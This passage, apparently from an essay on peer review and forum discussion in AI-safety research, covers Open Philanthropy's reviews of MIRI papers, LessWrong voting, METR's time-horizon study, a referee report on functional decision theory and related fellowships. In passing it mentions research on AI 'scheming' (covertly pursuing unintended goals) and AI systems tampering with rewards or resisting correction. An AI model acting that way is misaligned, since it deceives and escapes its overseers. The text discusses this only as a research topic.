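| Inductive coherence | Preprint | 20% / 60% / 20% | Two outside reviewers, neither impressed |
| Asymptotic convergence in online learning | Preprint | 35% / 57% / 8% | Two outside reviewers, both unfavourable |
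| Optimal predictors | Unpublished draft | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

The paper on HOL, a formal logic that computer programs use to check proofs, had already passed review at a specialist conference on theorem proving. In it, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar showed how the logic can reason about its own proofs, which a program might need if it had to verify a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel's theorems prevent such a system from proving its own consistency, so each extra layer of checking in their construction needs a slightly stronger mathematical assumption. The outside reviewer called the paper exceptionally well written and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

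The foundation's advisers also thought the paper was impressive, though both said they were not well qualified to judge the technical side. They were much less sure that it mattered. One found it about as promising as other proposals for AI-safety research. The other rated it "less promising than usual", on the grounds that advanced AI systems would probably reason by rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, so the problem would hardly arise. The conference had accepted the paper as a contribution to theorem proving, so its acceptance was not evidence that the paper would make AI safer.

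The paper on asymptotic convergence had not been through a conference, and the commissioned reviewers checked it as a good journal referee would. It concerns a forecaster who learns the right answers only after delays that can grow without limit, as happens with predictions about very long computations. One outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem, including a step that applied an inequality that holds for a fixed number to a random quantity. The reviewer thought the authors could probably repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares had written beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called this result incorrect. After the review, he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications, and MIRI updated the preprint.

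The two outsiders who read this paper also disagreed on other points. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, while the other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct argument. One believed no other paper had considered unbounded delays. The other listed several earlier works on delayed feedback and said at least one published theorem already covered the unbounded case. That reviewer also asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, and Soares replied that one section constructs an example in which that method fails.

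Reviewers mostly questioned the point of the inductive coherence paper, which offers a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet worked out, such as about one in ten that a particular distant digit of π is a 7. One reviewer observed that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, which rules out any practical use. Soares answered that existing theories of ideal reasoning cannot be computed at all, so he considered this progress. The same reviewer had glanced at a few other MIRI papers and wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities", but warned that the remark should be taken with a huge grain of salt.

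Soares agreed with much of the criticism. MIRI (2016), announcing the grant, called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. Soares's main defence was that neither preprint mattered much alone. One was about respecting logical relations between statements and the other about picking up statistical patterns, and the obvious methods for the two tasks turned out to be incompatible. Work on that conflict had led to logical induction, which MIRI thought far more important. If Soares was right, a reviewer who read only one of the papers could not have seen its value, and journal reviewers nearly always read papers one at a time.

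MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. In an email written before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected the most useful ideas to have such simple cores that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." This may be partly right, but any research group could use the same argument to discount any unfavourable review. Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative way of answering the question.

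The foundation concluded that the work it had reviewed was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Because of the reviews, it gave MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years. It said it made the grant despite "strong reservations" about the research because its own assessment might be wrong, few others were working on the problem, MIRI had been early in describing the difficulty of giving AI the right values, and MIRI's senior staff had put a lot of time into the review.

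In October 2017, the date given by Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the figure it had turned down. Open Philanthropy attributes the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. It had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical on balance. A critic on the EA Forum complained that the explanation was extremely brief for a grant more than seven times the size of the first, and that the logical induction paper had not appeared in any peer-reviewed journal.

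One enthusiast among many sceptics is weak evidence that a result is important, particularly when the funder has been looking for enthusiasts. But the foundation only wanted to know whether MIRI's work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, and one well-informed enthusiast is some evidence of that. A journal editor with the same reviews would probably have had to reject the paper.

Open Philanthropy used outside reviewers for *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote there in 2021. Carlsmith split the argument that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity into six steps and gave each a probability, conditional on the earlier ones. Multiplying 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% gives a risk of about 5% by 2070. (He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.) Reviewers gave their own probabilities for the steps, and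 Carlsmith published these with their comments. Among the reviewers, Thorstad estimated the risk at 0.00002% and Soares at more than 77%.

A journal editor would have had to turn those two reports into one decision. Publishing them shows readers how much informed people disagree and, because all the reviewers filled in the same six steps, roughly where they disagree. It also shows that nobody's endorsement of the report can settle the probability, since the reviewers disagreed after reading the same argument.

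### Posts, votes and the yearly review

A post on LessWrong goes through a looser process with no fixed end. Moderators review a new member's first contributions, but an established member's posts appear immediately. Readers vote posts up or down, and votes count for more when they come from members whose earlier writing has earned more votes. Members can also cast a "strong" vote, which counts for several ordinary ones. The site uses a post's vote total and age to decide how prominently to display it. Readers vote on comments in the same way and can separately record whether they agree, so they can mark an argument as useful and still think it wrong.

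Weighting votes makes it harder for a crowd of new accounts to push up a bad post, but it also gives the taste of long-standing members more influence. If a veteran's vote is worth five points and a newcomer's is worth one, two veterans outvote nine newcomers. Because vote totals affect which posts people see, the first few voters influence how many others read a post.

On the Alignment Forum, only members can post or comment directly, and only their votes count toward scores. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, where other readers can respond. The forum vets members when they join, but no editor has to approve their posts after that, even on subjects far from what they know.

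Every December since 2019, LessWrong members have reassessed posts from the previous calendar year. They nominate posts that still seem valuable, write reviews of them, and then vote. Because the posts are by then one to two years old, reviewers can ask whether anyone used the idea or whether a prediction came true. Few journals do anything similar. Each voter has a fixed budget, and stronger votes use up more of it, roughly in proportion to the square of their strength, which discourages spending everything on one favourite. The site displays the winners, and for some years it printed them as books. However, the voters come from the same membership that originally liked the posts, and they don't include people who left the site because they thought its ideas were wrong.

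### Wei Dai and David Thorstad on open discussion

Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, argued in 2017 that public forum discussion filters research better than review before publication. Dai was answering academics who said that without review they would be overwhelmed by cranks and already refuted ideas. Dai replied that specialists on a forum can quickly judge articles in their own field, and for everything else they can look at the votes and comments of people who know more. Each specialist sees all the work, including what an editor would have rejected, and only one of them has to notice something promising and point it out to the others. Dai also thought that public comment makes critics more careful, since anyone who dismisses a good paper does so publicly.

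Dai's filter is attractive because a strange but correct paper needs to convince only one of many readers. Suppose such a paper has a 5% chance of convincing any given specialist. The chance that it convinces at least one is about 14% with three reviewers and 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) with 50 specialists reading it on a forum. The same rule also lets in bad papers. If each specialist has a 2% chance of mistaking a particular flawed paper for a good one, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 recommends it. Other readers therefore need to check each recommendation. The filter also depends on having 50 specialists who read the paper.

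Several replies on LessWrong doubted that work published without a journal would be checked. One commenter wrote that picking out the cranks takes so much effort that academics had given up, as had the commenter on LessWrong. Dai suggested that busy academics could read only posts with many votes or praise from people they trust. That would save time, but earlier readers would then do the filtering that editors do at a journal. Another contributor found it very discouraging to post something and get no response. A third recalled that two anonymous reviewers had found important flaws in a paper they might have ignored had it gone straight online. A journal assigns someone to read a paper to the end, but long, technical forum posts on unfashionable questions may get no such reader.

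Thorstad's 2023 post criticizes the alternatives to journals. He argues that people who comment on forums have rarely spent years on the subject and often have no doctorate in any field. Reviewers are not anonymous, even when a foundation commissions them, so they have reason to flatter the author and the foundation paying them. They have even more reason to go along with the prevailing view if the foundation publishes their reviews for committed effective altruists. They also cannot block publication or insist on changes, and Thorstad had never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping a report after bad reviews.

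The 2016 review of MIRI does not fit Thorstad's description well. Open Philanthropy recruited specialists, kept them anonymous and published some very blunt criticism. The reviewers could not stop MIRI from posting its papers, two of which had been online since April. But after reading their reports, the foundation declined to give $1.5 million a year, which would matter more than a journal rejection to an organisation with an annual budget of about $2 million. The Carlsmith reviews come closer to what Thorstad describes, since most of the reviewers signed their comments and nobody was going to withdraw the report. Even so, Thorstad signed his own review and gave the lowest estimate of any reviewer.

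His objections apply better to ordinary forum comments, though the lack of specialists depends on the topic. Many members of the Alignment Forum do technical AI research for a living, and they may well know more about how training changes a model's behaviour than the reviewers a journal could recruit. Commenters on a LessWrong post about virology or international law don't have this advantage.

Dai and Thorstad also disagree about the effect of making comments public. Dai expects it to make critics careful, while Thorstad expects it to make them polite. Each could be right about different people. An established researcher with a secure post can risk being rude about a funder's favourite report, but a graduate student hoping for a grant from that funder cannot. Publicity may also discourage authors. When some researchers began writing long public reviews of other people's work on LessWrong,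 a reader warned them that the prospect might make some authors uncomfortable enough to write less.

Thorstad defends journals with a survey by Mark Ware in which 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary and 89% said it had improved their last published paper. Their approval was likely, since they publish through peer review and were describing papers that had passed it. Thorstad adds that a blog post takes him about four hours and a paper about four months. Much of the difference in quality must come from those months of work, which an author could also spend on a report.

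### One paper, a conference and a forum

A commenter on a copy of Thorstad's post on the EA Forum had put a paper through both kinds of checking. The peer-reviewed version had 7 citations and the preprint had 97. The commenter wrote that neither the reviewers' comments nor LessWrong's were better in every respect, but that in hindsight the strongest criticism, that growth was faster than exponential, had come only from LessWrong and Twitter.

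The comment does not name the paper, but the details fit METR's best-known study. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, they fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a standard version, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and reported that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The preprint came out in March 2025, and the paper later appeared in the main track of NeurIPS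 2025.

If growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes less time than the last, so forecasts reach month-long tasks much sooner than under exponential growth, where the doubling time is constant. Soon after the preprint appeared, one LessWrong reader predicted that horizons would rise well above the trend. The reader argued that long tasks depend heavily on background information, which models lacked but would soon have. Someone else opened a prediction market on the next doubling time.

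The pace did pick up. In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), put the increase over the nine months since publication at about sixfold. That means a doubling about every three and a half months, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have given a factor of 2.4. This supports the critics on speed, but a single change to a faster, steady exponential would produce the same figure. Only a doubling time that keeps shrinking would distinguish continuing acceleration from a single change. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, accepts that METR's own measure probably grows exponentially. It argues that a horizon measured relative to human performance would grow hyperbolically, which is faster than any exponential, and that METR understates progress by using the same success rate for tasks of every length. Kwa and colleagues had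 already said in their abstract that the trend might have accelerated since 2024, so the forum critics were extending the authors' own doubt.

Other criticism on LessWrong pointed the other way. *How to game the METR plot* argues that people were reading too much into very few tasks (14, by its count), and that because the topics were public, an AI company could train towards them, perhaps by accident. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticizes people who used the trend to justify forecasts that advanced AI would arrive very soon. In 2026 its author added a note saying, "It looks like I was wrong!" These objections appeared at different times, and a reader who found one could see its votes but could not have known whether it would hold up. Even if a forum collects every criticism, someone still has to identify the best one in time for it to be useful.

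The preprint was called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and the conference version changed "Long Tasks" to "Long Software Tasks". The new title is narrower, which addresses an obvious worry about generalising from software to other work. Conference reviewers often ask for this kind of change, but forum readers could also have prompted it, or the authors could have made it unprompted.

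The citation counts are weak evidence of which version readers trusted, because the preprint had a head start of several months and researchers tend to go on citing whichever version they read first. Some of the 97 may also have known that NeurIPS had accepted the paper. But the counts do suggest that few people waited for the reviewers. By the author's account, the only person who ever said that the paper was untrustworthy before peer review said so on the EA Forum, which Thorstad thinks relies too little on such review.

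Neither set of critics could control how readers interpreted the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The METR author complained in January that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, and that some mistake the horizon for the length of time an AI can work by itself.

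Checking has also continued long after acceptance. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), an October preprint, reproduces the graph from METR's public data and fits other statistical models to the data, borrowing methods that psychologists use to score tests. A conference reviewer with a few hours and several other papers to read is unlikely to attempt that. Outsiders could do it because METR had released the data, which no forum rule required.

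### Shared assumptions

Criticism after publication can arrive too late to affect readers' first impressions. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, and it had already reached a wide audience when a critic published a detailed critique of the model behind its forecasts. The economist Tyler Cowen praised the critique and said the authors should have submitted their work to a journal. A defender of the forecast found this baffling, and a LessWrong commenter replied that a journal would have provided this kind of criticism before publication. That is optimistic, since journal reviewers do not usually rebuild a model from scratch. But the authors could have commissioned such a critique first, as Open Philanthropy did for MIRI's papers.

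The timing of comments doesn't help if everyone who comments starts from the same assumption. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, made this kind of complaint about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their preprint, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, but he found from video recordings that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers read human traits into animals, relied on anecdotes and had no strong theory to test, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. Among other things, they want clearer hypotheses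 and proper control conditions.

Someone who worries about AI can fairly reply that a model that deceives its users is dangerous whether or not it "intends" anything, but the experiment still needs a control. If a model deceives people only when the experimenter has all but told it to, the experiment provides little evidence of what it would do otherwise.

The comparison with ape-language research is also awkward for defenders of journals. *Science* published the early report on Washoe, the first of the famous signing chimpanzees, in 1969, after its reviewers had accepted the claim. Ten years later it published Terrace's reanalysis, in which he overturned the field's hopes by going back to his own recordings. Researchers who study scheming in AI and post their transcripts let anyone do the same kind of rereading. But someone who doubts the whole idea has to want to do it, and such sceptics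 are scarce on forums where most members already take scheming seriously.

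## Whether academic disciplines take up the work

Sceptics can criticise only the work they come across, and most academics find new work through channels that rarely include forum posts. Someone starting on a topic searches a database such as Web of Science or Scopus, which index journal articles, conference papers and some books, and then follows the references in whatever looks useful. After a few years somebody writes a review article that organises the accumulated papers. Lecturers put the review and some of the papers on reading lists, and doctoral students look there for a thesis topic. Disciplinary uptake, meaning the use of a work by an established academic field, mostly happens through these steps.

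Bibliographic databases usually leave out forum posts. A database needs a named author, an abstract, a venue and a list of references, but many LessWrong authors use pseudonyms and link to their sources instead of listing them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, assembled 3,550 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. They left out blog posts because these "usually do not have useful associated metadata", not because of their quality.

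Philosophers have a less selective index, PhilArchive, whose *Results for 'AI safety'* include both journal articles and manuscripts that no journal has accepted. One manuscript, which argues that attempts to control advanced AI will fail, has four recorded citations. Its author had to write it as a paper and upload it, but did not need a referee's approval.

Ideas from academic disciplines also fail to reach existential-risk research. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations, ignore mainstream venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. A peer reviewer would probably have asked for a literature search, which would have turned up at least some of those methods.

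### Krueger's argument and the replies

In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger reported the reasons researchers gave him for not publishing when he argued that they should. When they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, he answered that people they had never met might have useful expertise, and that machine-learning researchers were starting to take safety seriously as AI improved. When they said they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, he suggested that they learn or hire someone. When they said that nobody had the time or wanted to do it, he concluded that the problem was incentives and that funders should make grants conditional on "legible" work, meaning work that outsiders can read and assess.

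Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who do not publish academically are protected from competition. Anyone who wants to join in has to talk to them, and better-qualified rivals are unlikely to show that their work is wrong or out of date. He said he was describing what the incentives reward, not accusing anyone of bad motives. One reader objected that anybody can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, whereas many journals charge for access. Another thought it more likely that people find academic formatting dull and so exaggerate the burden, which would explain the same behaviour without any strategy. But Krueger could be right about the effect even if nobody intends it, since specialists who never find an open web page are unlikely to challenge the work on it.

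Steven Byrnes, who studies AI alignment using ideas from neuroscience, gave the fullest reply. He had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. He thought researchers have to divide their time between figuring things out, explaining the results to others worried about existential risk, and explaining them to machine-learning researchers. Krueger wanted more of the last, but Byrnes expected computer scientists in universities to keep doing it anyway because it is part of their job. He thought that for some projects, getting a paper into a conference would halve the time left for everything else, and would do more damage if it also changed which problems people chose. He distinguished "actual progress" from "legible signs of progress" and pointed out that people receive grants, jobs and status for the signs. If he is right, a funder who pays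 for legibility strengthens an incentive that is already too strong.

Byrnes also denied that he was cut off from scientists. He wrote some posts for neuroscientists, assuming their background knowledge and avoiding forum jargon, and he emailed researchers whose work he discussed to ask for comments before posting. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on journal papers. Occasionally, he said, a researcher told him that he might be the first person to have read their peer-reviewed paper closely, apart from their collaborators and the referees.

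This is one person's unchecked impression of his own reach. Another commenter, who published in both places, pointed out that his reach also depends on unusual energy. Most people would find it harder to win over strangers by email than to publish, especially early in their careers and without a doctorate. Another reader had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning, who assumed that an author they hadn't heard of was unknown for a reason, or could not connect the argument to any mathematics or code they could check.

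A further reply treated publication as a public good. An author does the work of writing a paper, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who act only in their own interest will publish too little. That is a fair point about individuals, but Byrnes's objection was that the field also loses the research the author would otherwise have done. Much therefore depends on whether writing a paper improves research or takes time away from it. The commenter who published in both places thought that forum authors can easily mistake duplicated or half-worked-out ideas for progress, where a referee would quickly recognise them for what they are. Referees' reports are normally confidential, but a philosopher has published one on a well-known piece of work from MIRI.

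### A referee's report on functional decision theory

Decision theorists study which option a rational agent should choose. In causal decision theory (CDT), the usual starting point, the agent picks the act with the best expected effects. In its main rival, evidential decision theory, the agent picks the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a replacement for both in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed procedure, which other people may have predicted or copied, and picks the output that would lead to the best results.

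The difference is clearest in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The left box always holds $1,000. The right box holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Suppose you can see the million. If you follow causal decision theory (CDT), you take both boxes, because the money is already there and taking both gets you an extra $1,000. If you follow functional decision theory (FDT), you leave the $1,000, because a procedure that told you to take both would probably have led the predictor to leave the right box empty.

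In symbols, write P(*o* | suppose *s*) for the probability of outcome *o* if *s* were the case, and U(*o*) for its value. The two theories rank an act *a* in a decision problem *x* by these sums over the possible outcomes:

- CDT: Σ P(*o* | suppose you do *a*) × U(*o*)
- FDT: Σ P(*o* | suppose FDT's output for *x* is *a*) × U(*o*)

If the predictor is accurate 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. Yet whatever the right-hand box contains, a person gets $1,000 more by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares think the averages show that taking one box is rational. Most defenders of causal decision theory think they show only that the predictor rewards irrational people.

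Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal and put most of his report on his blog at the end of 2018. The post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains that he recommended allowing resubmission after major revisions. The paper had already been revised once and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it.

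Schwarz thought functional decision theory (FDT) was wrong. If a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1, an FDT agent refuses, because people who are known to refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz called this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. But he admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises, and he did not treat his disagreement as a reason to reject the paper. "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers," he wrote.

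The standards he applied were that a paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had met only the first. His main complaints were these:

- **They ran together two different suppositions.** In some passages they asked what would happen if the agent took one box, and in others what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. If you can see that the right box is empty, then taking it alone gets you nothing, whatever FDT recommends. Schwarz suggested that they use only the supposition about FDT.
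- **They did not explain how to suppose something impossible.** FDT is a mathematical function, so if its output for a problem is "take one box", the supposition that its output is "take both" is a mathematical falsehood. Anything at all follows from a falsehood of that kind, including that the right box is full and that it is empty. Without a rule for deciding what would follow, nobody can work out the probabilities in the FDT sum. Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged this as the main open question.
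- **They claimed a theorem too easily.** James Joyce had proved for CDT that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares said that the proof could be adapted straightforwardly. Schwarz replied that it requires coherent probabilities after a supposition, which an impossible supposition seems to rule out.
- **They said that FDT agents "outperform" others without a neutral measure of performance.** A CDT agent who is already facing the blackmailer does better than an FDT agent in the same position.
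- **They left out predecessors.** David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" contain similar proposals, and the paper mentioned neither.
- **They criticised rival theories with familiar cases** and did not deal with the answers that defenders of those theories had already given.

The referee's complaint about missing predecessors resembles Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 complaint about Yudkowsky's "volition". Adding the predecessors would have taken a few days, and that part of the report supports people who regard academic publishing as a set of customs. The referee's other objections are harder to dismiss as matters of custom. The theory itself lacks a rule for impossible suppositions, and the confusion between two suppositions would mislead forum readers as much as journal readers. On this evidence, most of what the referee wanted would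 have improved the research.

Schwarz was only one referee, and he defends CDT, the theory the paper criticizes. He wrote that he knew of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict, so he was unlikely to accept the paper's criticisms. He still thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision. He denied that the authors' position outside academia had counted against them, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

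Because the report was public, supporters of the theory could answer it. One reader argued that if the predictor never errs, most of the cases in which FDT agents do worse cannot occur. Schwarz replied that he had meant predictors who are sometimes wrong. On LessWrong, another supporter argued that a person facing blackmail might exist only in the blackmailer's calculations, in which case refusing would help the real person. Schwarz wrote that he could see what was probably meant, but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice. These exchanges continued into 2020, and neither side changed its position much. Philosophers rarely discuss a rejected paper in public at such length.

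William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019 on a forum rather than in a journal. He wrote that many rationalists took the theory very seriously but academic decision theorists did not, and that, with one exception, the academics had said little about it in public. He warned readers that he would probably not have time for their comments.

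### The paper that a journal accepted

By then Soares had written another defence of the theory with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher. "Cheating Death in Damascus" takes its title from a puzzle in which Death has predicted which city you will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. If you decide to stay in Damascus, you have a reason to flee to Aleppo, and if you decide on Aleppo, you have a reason to stay, so a CDT agent never settles. An FDT agent accepts that Death will have predicted either choice, so it doesn't pay for a pointless journey. MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper, and mentioned that the journal had once come second in a poll on the quality of philosophy journals.

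Within about a year, one philosophy journal had rejected a defence of FDT and a more prestigious one had accepted another, so philosophers were evidently willing to publish the theory. The second journal's referees do not seem to have made their reports public, so it is hard to say what made the difference. Levinstein's training is an obvious possible reason, since a co-author who already knows the literature can supply most of what Schwarz found missing before a referee sees the paper. Muehlhauser had expected this in 2011, when he recommended working with established academics.

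Not everyone adopted the article as the standard reference after it was accepted. When Schwarz returned to related questions in a 2022 blog post, he cited the preprint by Yudkowsky and Soares, which he had helped to keep out of a journal, rather than the published article. The philosopher Preston Greene had already mentioned FDT in a 2018 academic book on Newcomb's problem, describing it as an improvement on another recent theory. A few citations cannot show how far a field has absorbed an idea, but they do show that philosophers cited the theory before and without a journal's approval.

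Schwarz faulted Yudkowsky and Soares for not mentioning Fisher's disposition-based theory, yet he listed it in his own references without a date or a journal, as philosophers usually cite an unpublished manuscript. He expected authors to know the relevant work, whether or not a journal had published it.

### Paying philosophers to work on AI safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, paid people who already knew how to write for journals rather than teaching independent researchers to do so. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered doctoral students and recent graduates in philosophy $60,000 each, plus student fees and help with housing, to work on conceptual problems from January to August 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $1,433,000 to support the fellowship, a workshop on making AI models more robust, and some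 competition prizes.

CAIS counts eighteen original papers from the fellowship. That comes to less than $80,000 of the grant per paper, since part of the money went elsewhere. By late October 2023, the programme's news page listed nine drafts, four newspaper or magazine opinion pieces, and four articles in journals including *Inquiry* and *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Halfway through the fellowship, the fellows also posted their drafts on the Alignment Forum for comments, under the title *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*.

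The organisers also arranged a special issue on AI safety in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading general philosophy journal, with submissions due in November 2023. A journal that has announced AI safety as its theme cannot reject a paper for being about AI safety, so a special issue removes that obstacle to publication. The guest editors were Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, one of the fellows, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. They were well placed to recognise good work on the subject, and perhaps more inclined than most editors to think it important.

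One fellow's paper seems to have taken both routes in turn. William D'Alessandro had a draft called "Is Deontological AI Safe?" in May 2023, on whether an AI that follows moral rules would be less dangerous than one that aims for the best outcome. Apparently the same paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* a year later as "Deontology and safe artificial intelligence" (D'Alessandro 2024).

Some of the fellows have since written articles that introduce the subject to other philosophers. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the research directions in AI safety where philosophers can contribute most, such as supervising systems that are more capable than their designers, and corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept correction. Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), also in *Philosophical Studies*, describe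 the field as an academic discipline that includes speculative work on aligning advanced AI with human interests. For that work they cite books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. A lecturer planning a course could start from either article instead of forum posts.

*Philosophy of AI*, a journal that charges neither readers nor authors, also publishes on the subject. Löhr's *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"* first introduces an article by Herman Cappelen, a colleague, and Simon Goldstein, who was also a CAIS fellow. They set out four ways humanity might survive AI and argue that AI would destroy humanity only if all four failed.

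Much of this uptake comes from people whom an AI-safety organisation selected and paid. A philosopher who took up the subject without a grant, or wrote an article attacking it, would be better evidence that the discipline is interested. But the fellows keep their influence after the funding ends. Kirk-Giannini, for example, is an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark, according to CAIS's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, so he has students to teach.

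PIBBSS, another fellowship from the same year, shows that outreach need not lead to journals. It brings in researchers from fields that study complex behaviour in living things and societies, and in 2023 its organisers had fellows write reports at the start, middle and end of their projects. In *Retrospective*, the organisers credit the reports with increasing the amount and quality of legible output, and say that about 170 people visited the closing symposium. They also valued public projects for feeding ideas back into discussions of AI safety. This approach introduces academics to the questions discussed on the forums but does less to bring the answers back to their own fields.

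### How a literature review describes the field

The databases researchers use to summarise a field affect what it appears to be about. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) set out to test the common idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term from some stage of a system's life, such as design or deployment. They ended the search on 1 November 2023. To catch important work that the databases lacked, they also followed citations from 11 influential works to related papers.

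The database search found 2,666 papers and the citation search another 117. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh screened titles and abstracts, then read the remaining papers in full. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383, about 14% of the total, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that makes a model unreliable. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which covers AI systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. This category includes the few papers that deal directly with existential risk.

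In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) reported that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested ways to reduce a risk, and that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. She argued that lawmakers should treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine.

The finding is sound as a description of peer-reviewed research, but the method could hardly have given a different result. Much of the work on existential risk from AI appeared on forums and in institutes' own reports, which neither database covers well. The word "robust" also brings in a large technical literature on noisy data, most of whose authors never thought of themselves as part of an AI-safety movement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledged the first problem, warning that their paper omits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they call central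 platforms for some communities, and that its findings are not exhaustive. Kasirzadeh's essay for policymakers leaves out the warning and refers simply to "published research on AI safety".

Their 2026 study allows a rough check because it also includes papers from individual researchers and from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations, such as MIRI, METR, Redwood Research and Oxford's FHI.

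| | 2025 review | 2026 study, AI-safety papers only |
|---|---|---|
| Search closed | 1 November 2023 | 9 July 2025 |
| Sources | Web of Science, Scopus and citations from 11 influential works | The 383 papers from the review, plus 1,397 from organisations and individuals |
| Papers | 383 | 1,780 |
| Most common type of risk | Noise and outliers | Badly specified systems, including poor modelling choices and flawed tests |
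| Forum posts | None | None |

With the wider search, noise and outliers no longer ranked first, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the word "catastrophic" helped distinguish safety papers from ethics papers. Some of the change must come from the later date and the revised categories, so the comparison does not show how much came from adding organisations' papers. Still, 78% of the safety papers in the new collection were not in the original review, which suggests that its database search had missed a lot.

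The 2026 study took all 1,770 of its ethics papers from the proceedings of the two largest AI ethics conferences, both peer-reviewed. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from the earlier review and the organisations' websites. The study therefore compares conference papers with a mixture of preprints, reports and papers from many venues, and this difference in publishing route could explain some of the difference in vocabulary between the two fields.

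### Academic form without a journal

Several of the cases above were neither simply forum posts nor simply peer-reviewed papers, though Krueger's critics and supporters often argued as though those were the only options. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research, but they began their citation search from 11 works they considered highly influential, and they list at least three of these as arXiv preprints. One of these preprints is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which helped persuade machine-learning researchers that AI safety was worth studying. METR's time-horizon study also received far more citations as a preprint than as a conference paper.

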